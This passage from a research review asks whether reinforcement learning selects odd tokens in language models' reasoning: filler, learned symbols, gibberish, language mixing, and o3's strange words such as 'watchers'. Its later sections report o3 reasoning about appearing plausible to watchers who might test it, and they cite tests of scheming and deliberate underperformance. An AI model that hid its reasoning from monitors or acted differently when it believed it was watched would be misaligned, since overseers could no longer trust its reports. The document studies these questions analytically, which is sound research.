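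In a variant of the two-question test, researchers penalized the model more heavily the larger the share of its reasoning it spent on the second question, the only one that counted. They hoped it would do some of that work while reasoning about the first. When they also added a monitor, the model instead wrote at length about the first question, which made the second part a smaller share of the total. Deleting the long first part did not lower accuracy on the second question. The padding spread because it raised reward, even though it did not improve the answer. Length-based rewards can therefore select useless text in a way that outcome-only rewards do not.

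### Symbols that take their function from written reasoning

In the filler experiments, reward had to find a use for tokens that had none. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave the tokens a use first. They added 64 new symbols to a model's vocabulary and had it write a string of up to 128 of them, such as "C AE F A BB D", in place of its usual chain of thought. The symbols start with random internal representations, so at first they mean nothing to the model. A warm-up then alternates between two steps:

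1. The model trains on a question, a chain of thought in words, a string of symbols and the answer, in that order. The symbols can attend to the written chain, but the software blocks the answer from doing so. Anything the answer takes from the written chain has to pass through the numbers stored at the symbols.
2. The written chain goes away. The model writes a string of symbols from the question alone, and trains on that string followed by the correct answer.

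The symbols in step 1 are random in the first round, and the model chooses them itself in the two later rounds. GRPO follows the warm-up, with another language model scoring each response from 0 to 10. The symbols receive part of the credit for a good response, unlike the filler in the Qwen3-235B experiments.

The table gives results on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the text of the response as well as the reasoning.

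| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning in words | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Imitating reasoning in words, then reward | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Imitating answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
| One repeated "pause" token | 78.6% | 142 |
| Symbols, reward only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Symbols, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Symbols, warm-up and then reward | 90.8% | 144 |

With the full recipe, the model came within two points of the best verbal reasoner while writing less than a tenth as much. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it scored slightly higher than the verbal reasoner (58.8 against 58.1).

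The model still does some of its reasoning in words. On AIME 2025 it scored 24.4%, close to the verbal reasoner's 25.6%, but it wrote 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these can be symbols, so the other 3,300 or more must be ordinary text written after them, and the model presumably did much of its reasoning there. Even on an easy problem about a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, the model names Heron's formula, gives the area and shows the final division after the symbols.

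Models given reward training without the warm-up scored below their untrained versions on all three main benchmarks, for vocabularies from one symbol to 512. The comparison is a little unfair, because the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote ten times as much text. A model with the same reward training but no symbols would be a better control. Still, the warm-up added about six points on MATH-500 before any reward training, and almost nine with it.

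The covariance rule suggests why. A symbol with a random representation has no particular effect on the answer, so using it makes almost no difference to the reward. The warm-up creates such differences, and training can then reinforce the uses that earn more reward. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's small models similarly needed dense supervision before they could use dots. Ramji and colleagues think that much longer training from reward alone might eventually have the same effect as the warm-up, but they haven't shown it.

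Even so, the reward-only model stopped using the 64 symbols equally. One soon became the most common, several others later caught up with it, and some almost disappeared. Here the symbols did receive credit, so this run is a better test than the filler run of what reward does to meaningless tokens. Much as in the filler run, token frequencies changed a great deal without a clear gain in accuracy.

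The symbols seem to matter after the warm-up. Shuffling a string of them before the model answered lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.4% to 83.2% after the warm-up alone, and from 90.6% to 82.8% after reward training as well. The larger drop suggests that reward training made the order of the symbols more important, but a scrambled string may also disrupt a model more when it has trained longer on well-ordered ones. Swapping in the string from another question would be a stronger test of whether the symbols carry information specific to the question.

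After the full training, the symbols' frequencies came close to the curve that 1a3orn proposed as a test for a private language, and Ramji and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned reusable concepts. The reward-only model also used some symbols much more than others, though its frequencies fitted the curve less well. A symbol can become very common just because training keeps reinforcing symbols that are already common, so a close fit is weak evidence until someone works out what the symbols stand for.

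### Reasoning from the wrong maze

A model can also learn from chains of thought that are readable but irrelevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the models wrote a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to a minimum estimate of the steps remaining, then continues from the cell with the smallest total. If the search starts at column 1, row 1 and the goal is at column 4, row 3, then the cell to the right of the start is 1 step from the start and at least 2 + 2 = 4 steps from the goal. The log records this as "create 2 1 c1 c4". Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every line the models write.

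Models trained on correct logs found correct paths much more often than models trained on paths alone, but they often produced an invalid log followed by a correct path. The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but had the log of a search through a different maze. Models trained on the swapped logs did about as well as models trained on correct logs, and did better on types of maze that were not in the training data.

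In training, a swapped log was unrelated to the path that followed it, so reading the log could not help the models predict the path. The benefit must have come from something else. The log may have given the models extra tokens over which to compute. Or writing it may have taught them about grids, because a log from the wrong maze still records a real search, in which adjacent cells are treated as neighbours and distances add up. Training on equally long strings of dots would help to distinguish these explanations.

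Reinforcement learning with GRPO helped the models find more correct paths but did not make their logs more valid, and in some cases made them less valid. Models that had learned from swapped logs kept writing invalid ones and kept their lead. This is good evidence that outcome-only reward can leave irrelevant text in place as long as it does no harm. The logs were of some use, since models trained without any did worse, but the reward did not depend on whether they were valid.

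Other work shows that content does matter on some tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes models trained to multiply five-digit numbers and to solve dynamic programming problems, which build up an answer from a table of smaller answers. Removing all the words from their chains and leaving only numbers and symbols made little difference. When a single special token replaced the written digits of each intermediate number, the models did even better on multiplication, but worse on the dynamic programming problems, where the tokens had to store larger numbers. The models relied on the intermediate results, not the wording. The mazes may differ because the answer is itself a long list of moves, and a model can work out each move from the ones it has already written, whatever the log before them contains.

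*State over Tokens* (2025) generalizes this into a view of reasoning in which tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and their meaning in English may have little to do with that role. On this view, an invalid log could still contain something the model uses. This is a fair caution about models trained on correct logs, because the logs they write can contain errors and still be useful. It is harder to apply to models trained on swapped logs, because those logs gave them nothing to use in training.

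### When reward makes gibberish more common

All these experiments gave the models their odd tokens. In ordinary training, a model has to come up with them itself, as one did at Meta. *CWM* (2025) describes training an open-weights coding model with a variant of GRPO. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer in the early stages. But it "can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on software engineering tasks. On those tasks, the model works through up to 128 rounds of commands and gets one reward at the end, so a single success reinforces a lot of text.

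Meta's engineers stopped the growth in gibberish with a filter. It rejected any attempt containing a token that was among roughly the rarest fifth of the vocabulary and that the model had given a tiny probability, about a seventh of what it would have been if the model had picked from the whole vocabulary at random. If rejected attempts played no further part in training, the growth must have depended on updates from the gibberish attempts themselves, not just on updates from other attempts.

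This still doesn't show that the gibberish helped. It appeared in successful attempts, but a model can write some nonsense and still succeed. The model may have gradually learned to recover from gibberish, so that it no longer lowered the reward, and the gibberish may then have persisted through luck or shared weights. The run also had no KL penalty to discourage drift from the reference model. The engineers had already removed GRPO's division by answer length, so the bias from that division can't be the cause.

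A team in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried to get models to write gibberish and reported the results in January 2026. They used GRPO to train two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 and adding a small reward for unpredictable text worked best. In several runs on school maths problems, the smaller model wrote more and more stray tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose. Training at a temperature of 1.3, or without the extra reward, produced little or no gibberish.

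The stray tokens did not seem to help. The model wrote complete, readable reasoning between them and apparently learned to ignore them. The team judged this mostly by reading the outputs, so they may have missed some minor use. In a longer run on about 64,000 harder problems, the model still wrote some nonsense when the team sampled from it at the normal temperature. It had learned to do this at least partly from having to cope with noise.

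Some tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and the Chinese for "does not mean", appeared in several runs with different random seeds. If luck alone had determined which words were rewarded, they would have differed from run to run, so something in the original model must have made these words likely candidates. The team didn't establish what it was.

They also tried to produce shorthand by penalising the 7-billion-parameter model for missing a target length, but no shorthand appeared. With a target of 50 tokens, the model eventually stopped doing useful work and concentrated on writing exactly 50. When they lowered the target gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and stayed mostly readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. With a target of 500, the model sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space.

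Setting too long a target for the length of reasoning may produce gibberish more reliably. Another researcher trained Qwen3-4B to forecast events on prediction markets, a task so hard that reasoning hardly helped and the chains kept getting shorter. To stop this, the researcher penalised chains that strayed too far from a set length. With a target of about 600 tokens the model wrote normal text, with 1,000 it wrote strange text, and with 1,600 it wrote complete nonsense. The logs no longer exist, so this is only an anecdote, but it makes sense, because a model that must keep writing with nothing useful to add can meet the target with almost any text.

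The SPAR team got a similar result by reversing the KL penalty, so that the model was rewarded for moving away from its original outputs. The model often solved the problem in plain language as before, then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. Training selected these tokens only because they were an easy way to differ from the original outputs.

One reader of the SPAR results predicts that with longer training, models would learn to use the gibberish, because a model that gets even a little information from the gibberish already in its chain of thought will earn more reward than one that gets none. If so, deleting the gibberish would make no difference early in training but would lower performance later. The SPAR team agree that this could happen, but they saw no sign of it by the end of training in their runs.

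## Did language mixing help DeepSeek-R1-Zero reason?

R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is probably the best-known case of odd tokens that appeared in training without anyone supplying them. Many people infer from weak evidence that the mixing helped. DeepSeek-AI reported a slight loss of performance when it rewarded a model for keeping to one language, but that model wasn't R1-Zero, the loss appeared in coding but not in mathematics, and a second reward can lower accuracy whether or not mixing is useful. Experiments on other models support a narrower claim, that models often reason better in their strongest languages and that reward can move their reasoning into those languages.

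### What R1-Zero wrote

DeepSeek-AI began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each GRPO step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and that training ran for 10,400 steps. The rewards for a correct answer and for the required format had equal weight. The model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Little in this set-up kept the model's language from changing. The KL penalty's strength was 0.001, a fortieth of DeepSeekMath's. At that strength, the optional word in the earlier example would settle at about 2.7 times its original odds even if it raised the success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Training also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps.

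In the supplement to the 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-AI suggests that R1-Zero occasionally mixed languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. DeepSeek-AI didn't measure how much R1-Zero mixed languages, or in which direction.

Li and colleagues did measure it, on MATH-500 in English and in a Chinese translation. They ignored formulas and counted each switch between Chinese and English. The table shows the results for the Chinese questions.

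| Model | Main training after text prediction | Questions with a switch | Switches per question | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human ratings | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reward for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reward for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
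| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human ratings | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation, then several rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

On the English questions, R1-Zero and R1 never switched, and QwQ-32B-Preview switched on 0.6%.

R1-Zero therefore mixed languages less often than R1, although DeepSeek-AI had trained R1 partly to fix the problem. The most likely reason is that the researchers always took the most probable token when they ran the models, whereas DeepSeek-AI picked tokens at random according to their probabilities during training. Random picking would produce a Chinese word with a 2% chance about once in fifty times, but always taking the most probable token would never produce it.

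R1-Zero also seems to have switched rarely and stayed in the other language for a sentence or more, while R1 mostly inserted single words. Dividing the last column by the first column of figures suggests that when R1-Zero switched at all, about 7.5% of its tokens were in the other language, compared with 1.4% for R1.

The Qwen results fit the idea that outcome reward encourages language mixing, but the DeepSeek results hardly do, since R1-Zero switched languages on only slightly more questions than DeepSeek-V3. The models also differ in ways other than the reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary.

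### The language reward and its cost

For R1, DeepSeek-AI introduced a language reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target language is English and 20 of a chain's 400 words are Chinese, the reward is 380/400, or 0.95. DeepSeek-AI adds this number directly to the rest of the reward.

The company tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from R1 that also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. It trained the model for about 5,000 steps, once with the reward and once without. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward and gradually declined without it, though the chart's scale suggests that at least 86% of the words were still in the target language.

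Performance on AIME was comparable in the two runs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model with the language reward did slightly worse. DeepSeek-AI plots this loss without stating its size, but the chart's axis runs from 38% to 50%, so the gap is at most about 12 points. This result is the only basis for the "slight" loss of performance that later papers cite as a sign that mixing helps.

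The pattern doesn't fit that reading well. Most proposed benefits of mixing concern mathematics, where a Chinese or English term might be more exact, yet the mathematics score did not fall. The loss in coding might come from how the reward counts words. A chain of thought about a program contains English function names and commands. If these count as English words, the reward penalises a model for using them while it reasons in Chinese. DeepSeek-AI doesn't explain how it handled such words.

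### Why a second reward can lower accuracy

Even with the language reward, a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one in every case but one. The two tie when the correct answer is written entirely in the wrong language and the incorrect one entirely in the target language. The drop in performance is more likely to come from questions that the model already gets right.

Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct and correctly formatted. With outcome reward alone, the model would learn nothing from them. With the language reward added, suppose 15 answers score 1.00 and one scores 0.95 because it contains a few Chinese words. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the small difference becomes a large one. The mixed answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, the same advantages as if the mixed answer had been the only wrong one.

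On easy questions, then, the model receives full-sized updates that concern only language. The model uses the same weights for hard questions, so these updates can interfere with what it is learning there, even if Chinese words aren't useful. A fair control would be a reward of the same size for a harmless feature of style, such as the share of sentences shorter than 20 words. If that lowered the coding score as much, the drop from the language reward would not be evidence that language mixing helps.

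### Forcing QwQ to stay in Chinese

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of competing rewards by restricting the finished model instead of changing its training. They removed all English tokens from the options each time QwQ-32B-Preview chose its next token. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, equivalent to 28 of the 500 problems, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

The researchers point out that the restriction itself may do harm. Each time it takes effect, the model has to continue from a word it would not have chosen, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the unfamiliar text rather than the lack of language mixing. Occasionally banning the model's preferred Chinese word, so that it has to use a Chinese synonym, would show how much harm such interference does by itself. However, the same restriction raised accuracy on the fill-in problems from the Chinese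 college entrance examination, which would be unlikely if it were very harmful, though that set has only 118 problems.

The scores for questions in English help to explain why the two results differ.

| Test | English question | Chinese question, free to mix | Chinese question, Chinese only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| Chinese entrance examination | 84.3% | 87.7% | Above 87.7% |

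QwQ-32B-Preview almost never mixed languages on English questions, and it did best on MATH-500 when the questions were in English. On AIME 2024 it solved 16 of the 30 problems in English and 11 in Chinese. On the entrance examination, whose problems it had probably seen mostly in Chinese, it did best in pure Chinese. In both rows of the table, mixing ranks second, behind a single language. The simplest explanation is that the model reasons best in the language it has seen most often for that kind of problem. If so, mixing in English helps with a Chinese question when English is the model's stronger language for the task, and hurts when it isn't.

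The researchers also tested individual switches by having the model finish its answer with and without each one, then checking whether the result changed. These included switches they had forced at points where the model could plausibly have continued in either language. In the part of the MATH-500 data held out for testing, 1,699 of 2,144 switches (79%) made no difference to whether the answer was right, 241 (11%) helped and 204 (10%) did harm.

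Even these figures may overstate the effect of language. Changing one word alters the rest of a long derivation, so replacing a word with another in the same language would also turn some right answers wrong and some wrong ones right. The surplus of 37 helpful switches is small enough to be chance. On the entrance examination, the surplus was larger, with 382 helpful switches and 268 harmful ones over the whole data set, but the model did better when it could not switch at all, so the effects of single switches evidently don't add up to the effect of mixing as a whole.

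Finally, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help. They then used its predictions to block switches that looked harmful and force ones that looked helpful. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 on the entrance examination. These results don't add much to the case for mixing. Each test set held about a fifth of the problems, so the gains amount to between one and two problems out of 100 on MATH-500 and less than one out of 24 on the entrance examination. The probe's predictions on the entrance examination were also barely better than useless by the researchers' own measure.

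### Which script works best?

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study, covering 15 languages. It detected the language of each line and computed the entropy of the mixture, which is zero if every line is in one language and higher if several languages have similar shares. This measure misses single foreign words within a line, which Li and colleagues counted. A chain written entirely in English in reply to a Hindi question also scores zero.

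Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, entropy averaged 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. These patterns are consistent with a model switching to a stronger language when a question is hard, but they would also appear if difficulty caused mixing and the mixing didn't help.

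Distillation also increased mixing. On a set of logic puzzles, average entropy rose from 0.07 in the original Llama model to 0.23 in the version distilled from R1. Distillation trains a model to imitate examples and doesn't reward it for correct answers, so such a reward can't have selected the mixing in the distilled model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples were mostly in English and Chinese, so the model relied on those languages when given puzzles in others.

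To measure the effect on accuracy, they controlled the script, because software can separate Arabic letters from Latin ones more easily than French from English. They tested three models distilled from R1 on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if she is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

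The models had to reason in the permitted script but could write the final answer in any script. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters raised accuracy, and restricting it to the language's own script gave the worst results. Latin script raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115% in relative terms. For English, French and Chinese, the language's own script did about as well as no restriction, while requiring Chinese characters for English and French, or Latin script for Chinese, lowered accuracy.

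These results suggest that using a stronger language helps, but that alternating between languages does not. Permitting both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than permitting just one of them. Keeping Chinese puzzles in Chinese characters barely hurt performance, whereas the same kind of restriction lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score on MATH-500 by 5.6 points. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a puzzle about liars needs few technical terms. QwQ-32B-Preview also mixed languages much more than R1 did, and may have come to depend on English more.

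Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see which script the models used internally. For Hindi questions, the most likely token in the middle layers of the 70-billion-parameter model was usually in Latin script, and Hindi letters appeared only in the last layers. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the layers and the written reasoning. The correlations are high, between 0.72 and 0.996, but each is based on only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty would be correlated. The finding still makes it plausible that switching into English brings the written reasoning closer to what the layers already represent.

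An earlier study of logic puzzles, *Logic-RL* (Xie and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that it found higher accuracy in responses without language mixing. Li and colleagues object that the study used a smaller model and a single set of puzzles. The comparison also doesn't show that mixing caused the errors. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, and usually still failed. With that pattern, responses with a switch would be wrong more often even if the switch did no harm. Results for English, French and Chinese puzzles in the script experiment suggest that mixing is mostly neutral on this kind of task, at least for speakers of well-represented languages.

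### Reward can move reasoning into English

These experiments tested finished models, so they don't show whether training selected the mixing. The most relevant study on that question is *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), which tracked the language of the reasoning during training. It trained three small models with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into five languages, rewarding correct answers. The table gives some of its GSM8K results, with each model tested in the language it was trained in.

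| Model | Language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

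In several runs, the model switched almost entirely from the language of the question to English, which the paper calls cross-lingual collapse. In the Llama run on Ukrainian, the switch happened between about steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. The paper's explanation, which matches the covariance rule, is that the model occasionally reasons in English, these attempts succeed more often, and training makes English more likely. The choice of language comes early in the chain and affects everything after it, so it can affect the reward a lot.

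Llama's accuracy also improved without any collapse. It rose 16.3 points in Thai, where the model mostly kept to Thai, and 17.1 points in Ukrainian, where it switched to English. So a rise in accuracy that accompanies a change of language is not enough to show that the change caused it.

Preventing the change gives better evidence. A language reward kept Llama in Ukrainian and made the gain smaller, but the competing reward could again be the cause. The paper also prevented the change without an extra reward, by lowering the training temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 so the model sampled unlikely tokens less often. Ukrainian words then made up 81% of the text. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 65.6% instead of 70.9%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. On the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 37.4% instead of 47.6%, so about 85% of the gain disappeared.

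A lower temperature also reduces exploration, which may hurt learning for reasons unrelated to language. But two other measures, sampling only from the most likely tokens and training on four languages at once, had similar effects. All three lowered scores by 5 to 8 points on GSM8K and 10 to 15 on MATH-500. Together, these results make it likely that reasoning in English helped this model and that reward selected for it.

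Harder training problems also led to language switching. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept to Korean when it trained on GSM8K alone. When harder problems were added to the training set, the share of Korean words on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 14.5%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Practice on harder problems would be expected to raise that score anyway, so the result is better evidence of when models change language than of how much the change helps.

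This is the best evidence that reward can select a language, but it applies only partly to R1-Zero. The Ukrainian run ended with 96.8% English words, so reward selected English, and the mixture was a transitional stage. R1-Zero's base model also knew both languages well. In Chinese, the Llama and Qwen models in this study changed little. R1-Zero may have drifted towards English on some Chinese questions for the same reason as the small models, but that reason can't easily explain why it would put Chinese into an English derivation.

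The checkpoints that Li and colleagues examined give less clear evidence than their summary suggests. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were in English:

| Training step | Answers that mix languages | Score of mixed answers | Score of single-language answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
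| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

They state that mixed answers consistently scored higher than single-language ones, but at step 1,200 the mixed answers scored lower. All the percentages are consistent with 64 answers per checkpoint. If there were 64, the single-language score at step 1,200 comes from only nine answers. By step 1,800 every answer was mixed, so training had no single-language answers for comparison, and mixing could have persisted even if it had stopped being useful.

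### Three ways a switch could help

The best-supported explanation is that language mixing helps when the model switches into a language it was better trained in. This explains why Latin script helps with puzzles in Hindi, why Llama stopped using Ukrainian, and why QwQ-32B-Preview did best in English on one test and in Chinese on another. The benefit comes from the language the model switches to, so a model that used that language from the start should do at least as well.

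Switching languages could also help when the other language has a shorter or more exact expression. Li and colleagues found many examples that look like this. In a Chinese derivation, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The usual Chinese words for this can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined". Their probe replaced the Chinese name of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the English one. But these are interpretations of single examples, and nobody has shown that such words raise accuracy.

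Switching languages would in any case shorten answers very little. QwQ-32B-Preview made about seven switches in an average answer of 2,093 tokens, so if each one saved a token, the answer would be 0.3% shorter. R1-Zero also had no reward for brevity, and its answers grew longer throughout training. A shorter word could have earned it more reward only when an answer was about to reach the length limit. Training is more likely to have favored a word for being more exact than for being shorter, because a more exact word could prevent a mistake.

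The remaining possibility is that a switch marks a new line of thought, or helps to start one. In some of QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese answers, the model wrote that it might have made a mistake, continued with "or, maybe" in English, and stayed in English. Li and colleagues suggest that switching may reset the model's reasoning or bring up cues from the other language, an idea similar to 1a3orn's context refresh. But the model usually still got these problems wrong, so the examples give no sign of a benefit, though the problems were hard and the failures don't prove that switching was useless. An experimenter could test whether switching helps by stopping the model at such points and making it start a new approach, half the time in the same language and half the time in the other.

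Some language switches can be explained without assuming they help reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview often wrote "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in English in the middle of Chinese text. Li and colleagues suggest it may have copied these phrases from examples during imitation training.

### Non-Latin words in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, examined a nearly final version and found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha. The true amount of language mixing may be higher, because this count misses words in languages that use the Latin script, such as Spanish.

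According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them. They were also more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetition.

Better training in the other languages is unlikely to explain the mixing, because the model switched away from English, presumably its strongest language. The words made sense, which shows that they kept their meanings, but not that they helped the model reason. A Chinese word that works no better than the English one can still become more common through drift or shared weights.

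The link between foreign words and loops could have two explanations. When reasoning breaks down, the model may become less certain about its next token, which makes foreign synonyms more likely. Or a foreign word may help the model break out of a loop. We can't tell from Apollo's figures which explanation is right. One could test this by replacing the foreign word with its English equivalent as soon as it appears, letting the model continue, and checking whether the loop lasts longer.

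## What do the strange words in OpenAI's o3 do?

The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex seem to have kept their dictionary meanings. Many of the odd words in o3's reasoning are English, but they often don't have their usual meanings and sometimes don't seem to mean anything. Researchers could track how the use of a few, such as "watchers", changed during part of o3's training. Others, such as "disclaim" and "illusions", often appear in repetitive passages. There is little evidence that reward selected any of these words because they helped. The worst of the repetition seems to have come from safety training, which followed the stage that rewarded o3 for solving tasks.

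### Counting the words

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, compares in an appendix how often words occur in o3's reasoning and in general web text, looking for extreme differences. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in web text. For "marinade", 1a3orn gives exact ratios of 8,344 on science questions and 6,943 on alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives or disobeys people.

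A ratio like this depends heavily on how rare the word is on the web. A ratio of 8,344 would make "marinade" about one in 120 words of o3's reasoning if it were one in a million words on the web, but about one in 1,200 if it were one in ten million. Comparing the two tests avoids this problem because the web frequency cancels out. "Marinade" was about 20% more common on the science questions, which is why 1a3orn doubts that o3 uses it to hide its reasoning.

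1a3orn at first suspected that the published examples were heavily selected, perhaps the strangest one in a thousand. After seeing the counts, 1a3orn accepted that the words are very common, but noted that researchers still choose which passages the public sees.

Repetition inflates the counts. In one passage that nostalgebraist published, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, which adds 14 uses of "marinade" and 28 of "illusions". The share of transcripts that contain a word would better show how often o3 starts using it.

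The appendix also reports that the unusual words became more common during capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that made o3 better at solving tasks. Bronson Schoen, the study's first author, says their frequency started near zero and rose significantly. The words may have spread because they helped, but shared weights or luck could also explain the increase.

### Words that researchers could follow

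For OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined how o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios, at successive checkpoints from part of its capabilities training. They sorted the uses by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the scenario. In a scenario about falsified safety records, for example, a watcher might be a manager who reads the records (inside) or whoever is testing the model (outside). The words were rare at early checkpoints but became more common at later ones, and a larger share of the later uses referred to something outside the scenario.

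These words look less strange than "marinade". In one passage, o3 wrote, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts by hand to find such words.

Their result is good evidence that o3 came to use the words differently, but weaker evidence that the meanings changed, because the model also reasoned more about oversight and grading as training went on. Singers use "pitch" in its musical sense more often than footballers do, though the word has the same possible meanings for both. Likewise, "watchers" may have referred to testers more often only because o3 was thinking about testers more often. A stricter test would compare passages on the same subject from early and late in training and check whether "aggregator" had replaced a plainer word such as "grader". "Watchers" would probably show the least change, since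 calling people who may be watching "watchers" is close to ordinary English.

Of all o3's odd words, these are the most likely to work as shorthand. Deleting "watchers" from "watchers might check" would remove the model's record of who might check. But "graders" might have worked just as well, because if reasoning about how a task is graded raises reward, training reinforces whichever words happen to express that reasoning.

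o3 also uses "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as a loose term for things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. In the five scenarios it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", up to about 0.35 times per thousand tokens of reasoning. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but wrongly named another organisation, such as Redwood Research, as the tester. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use the name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing.

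Another term, "autop", is easy to misread. o3 sometimes mentioned an "OpenAI autop grader", and one reader took "autop" to be the name of a particular piece of OpenAI's testing software. After looking at more examples, Schoen thinks it is general shorthand for many things to do with test software. Schoen guesses that it comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically.

"Myself" is less clear. Schoen thinks o3 often uses it for the part of itself that writes the chain of thought, as distinct from ChatGPT, which writes the reply. nostalgebraist had the same idea but came to doubt it. One transcript from OpenAI contains both "Myself (analysis channel)", which refers to the chain of thought, and "Myself as ChatGPT", so in that passage, at least, the word doesn't distinguish the two.

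### Disclaim, illusions, overshadow

Readers can sometimes guess what "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" mean. When o3 wrote that a developer's rule "overshadows user instruction", the word evidently meant that the rule takes priority. "They may test overshadow" is harder to interpret, because o3 uses the word as a noun. In the worst passages, the words follow one another with no apparent grammar.

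One commenter suggested that such words are just padding. Another pointed out that o3 also uses "overshadows" and "disclaimers", often where another word would be more natural. "Overshadow" and "overshadows" have no tokens in common, so a change affecting only the token for "overshadow" would not make "overshadows" more likely. If o3 overuses both, it has probably learned something about the word, not just one token. By contrast, "illusions" and "marinade" never changed form to fit the sentence in the examples this commenter examined.

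"Marinade" often appears in a set phrase. In the transcripts from one test of whether o3 would deliberately underperform, the word occurs 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Once o3 has written the first words of the phrase, the rest are easy to predict, so they can add very little information.

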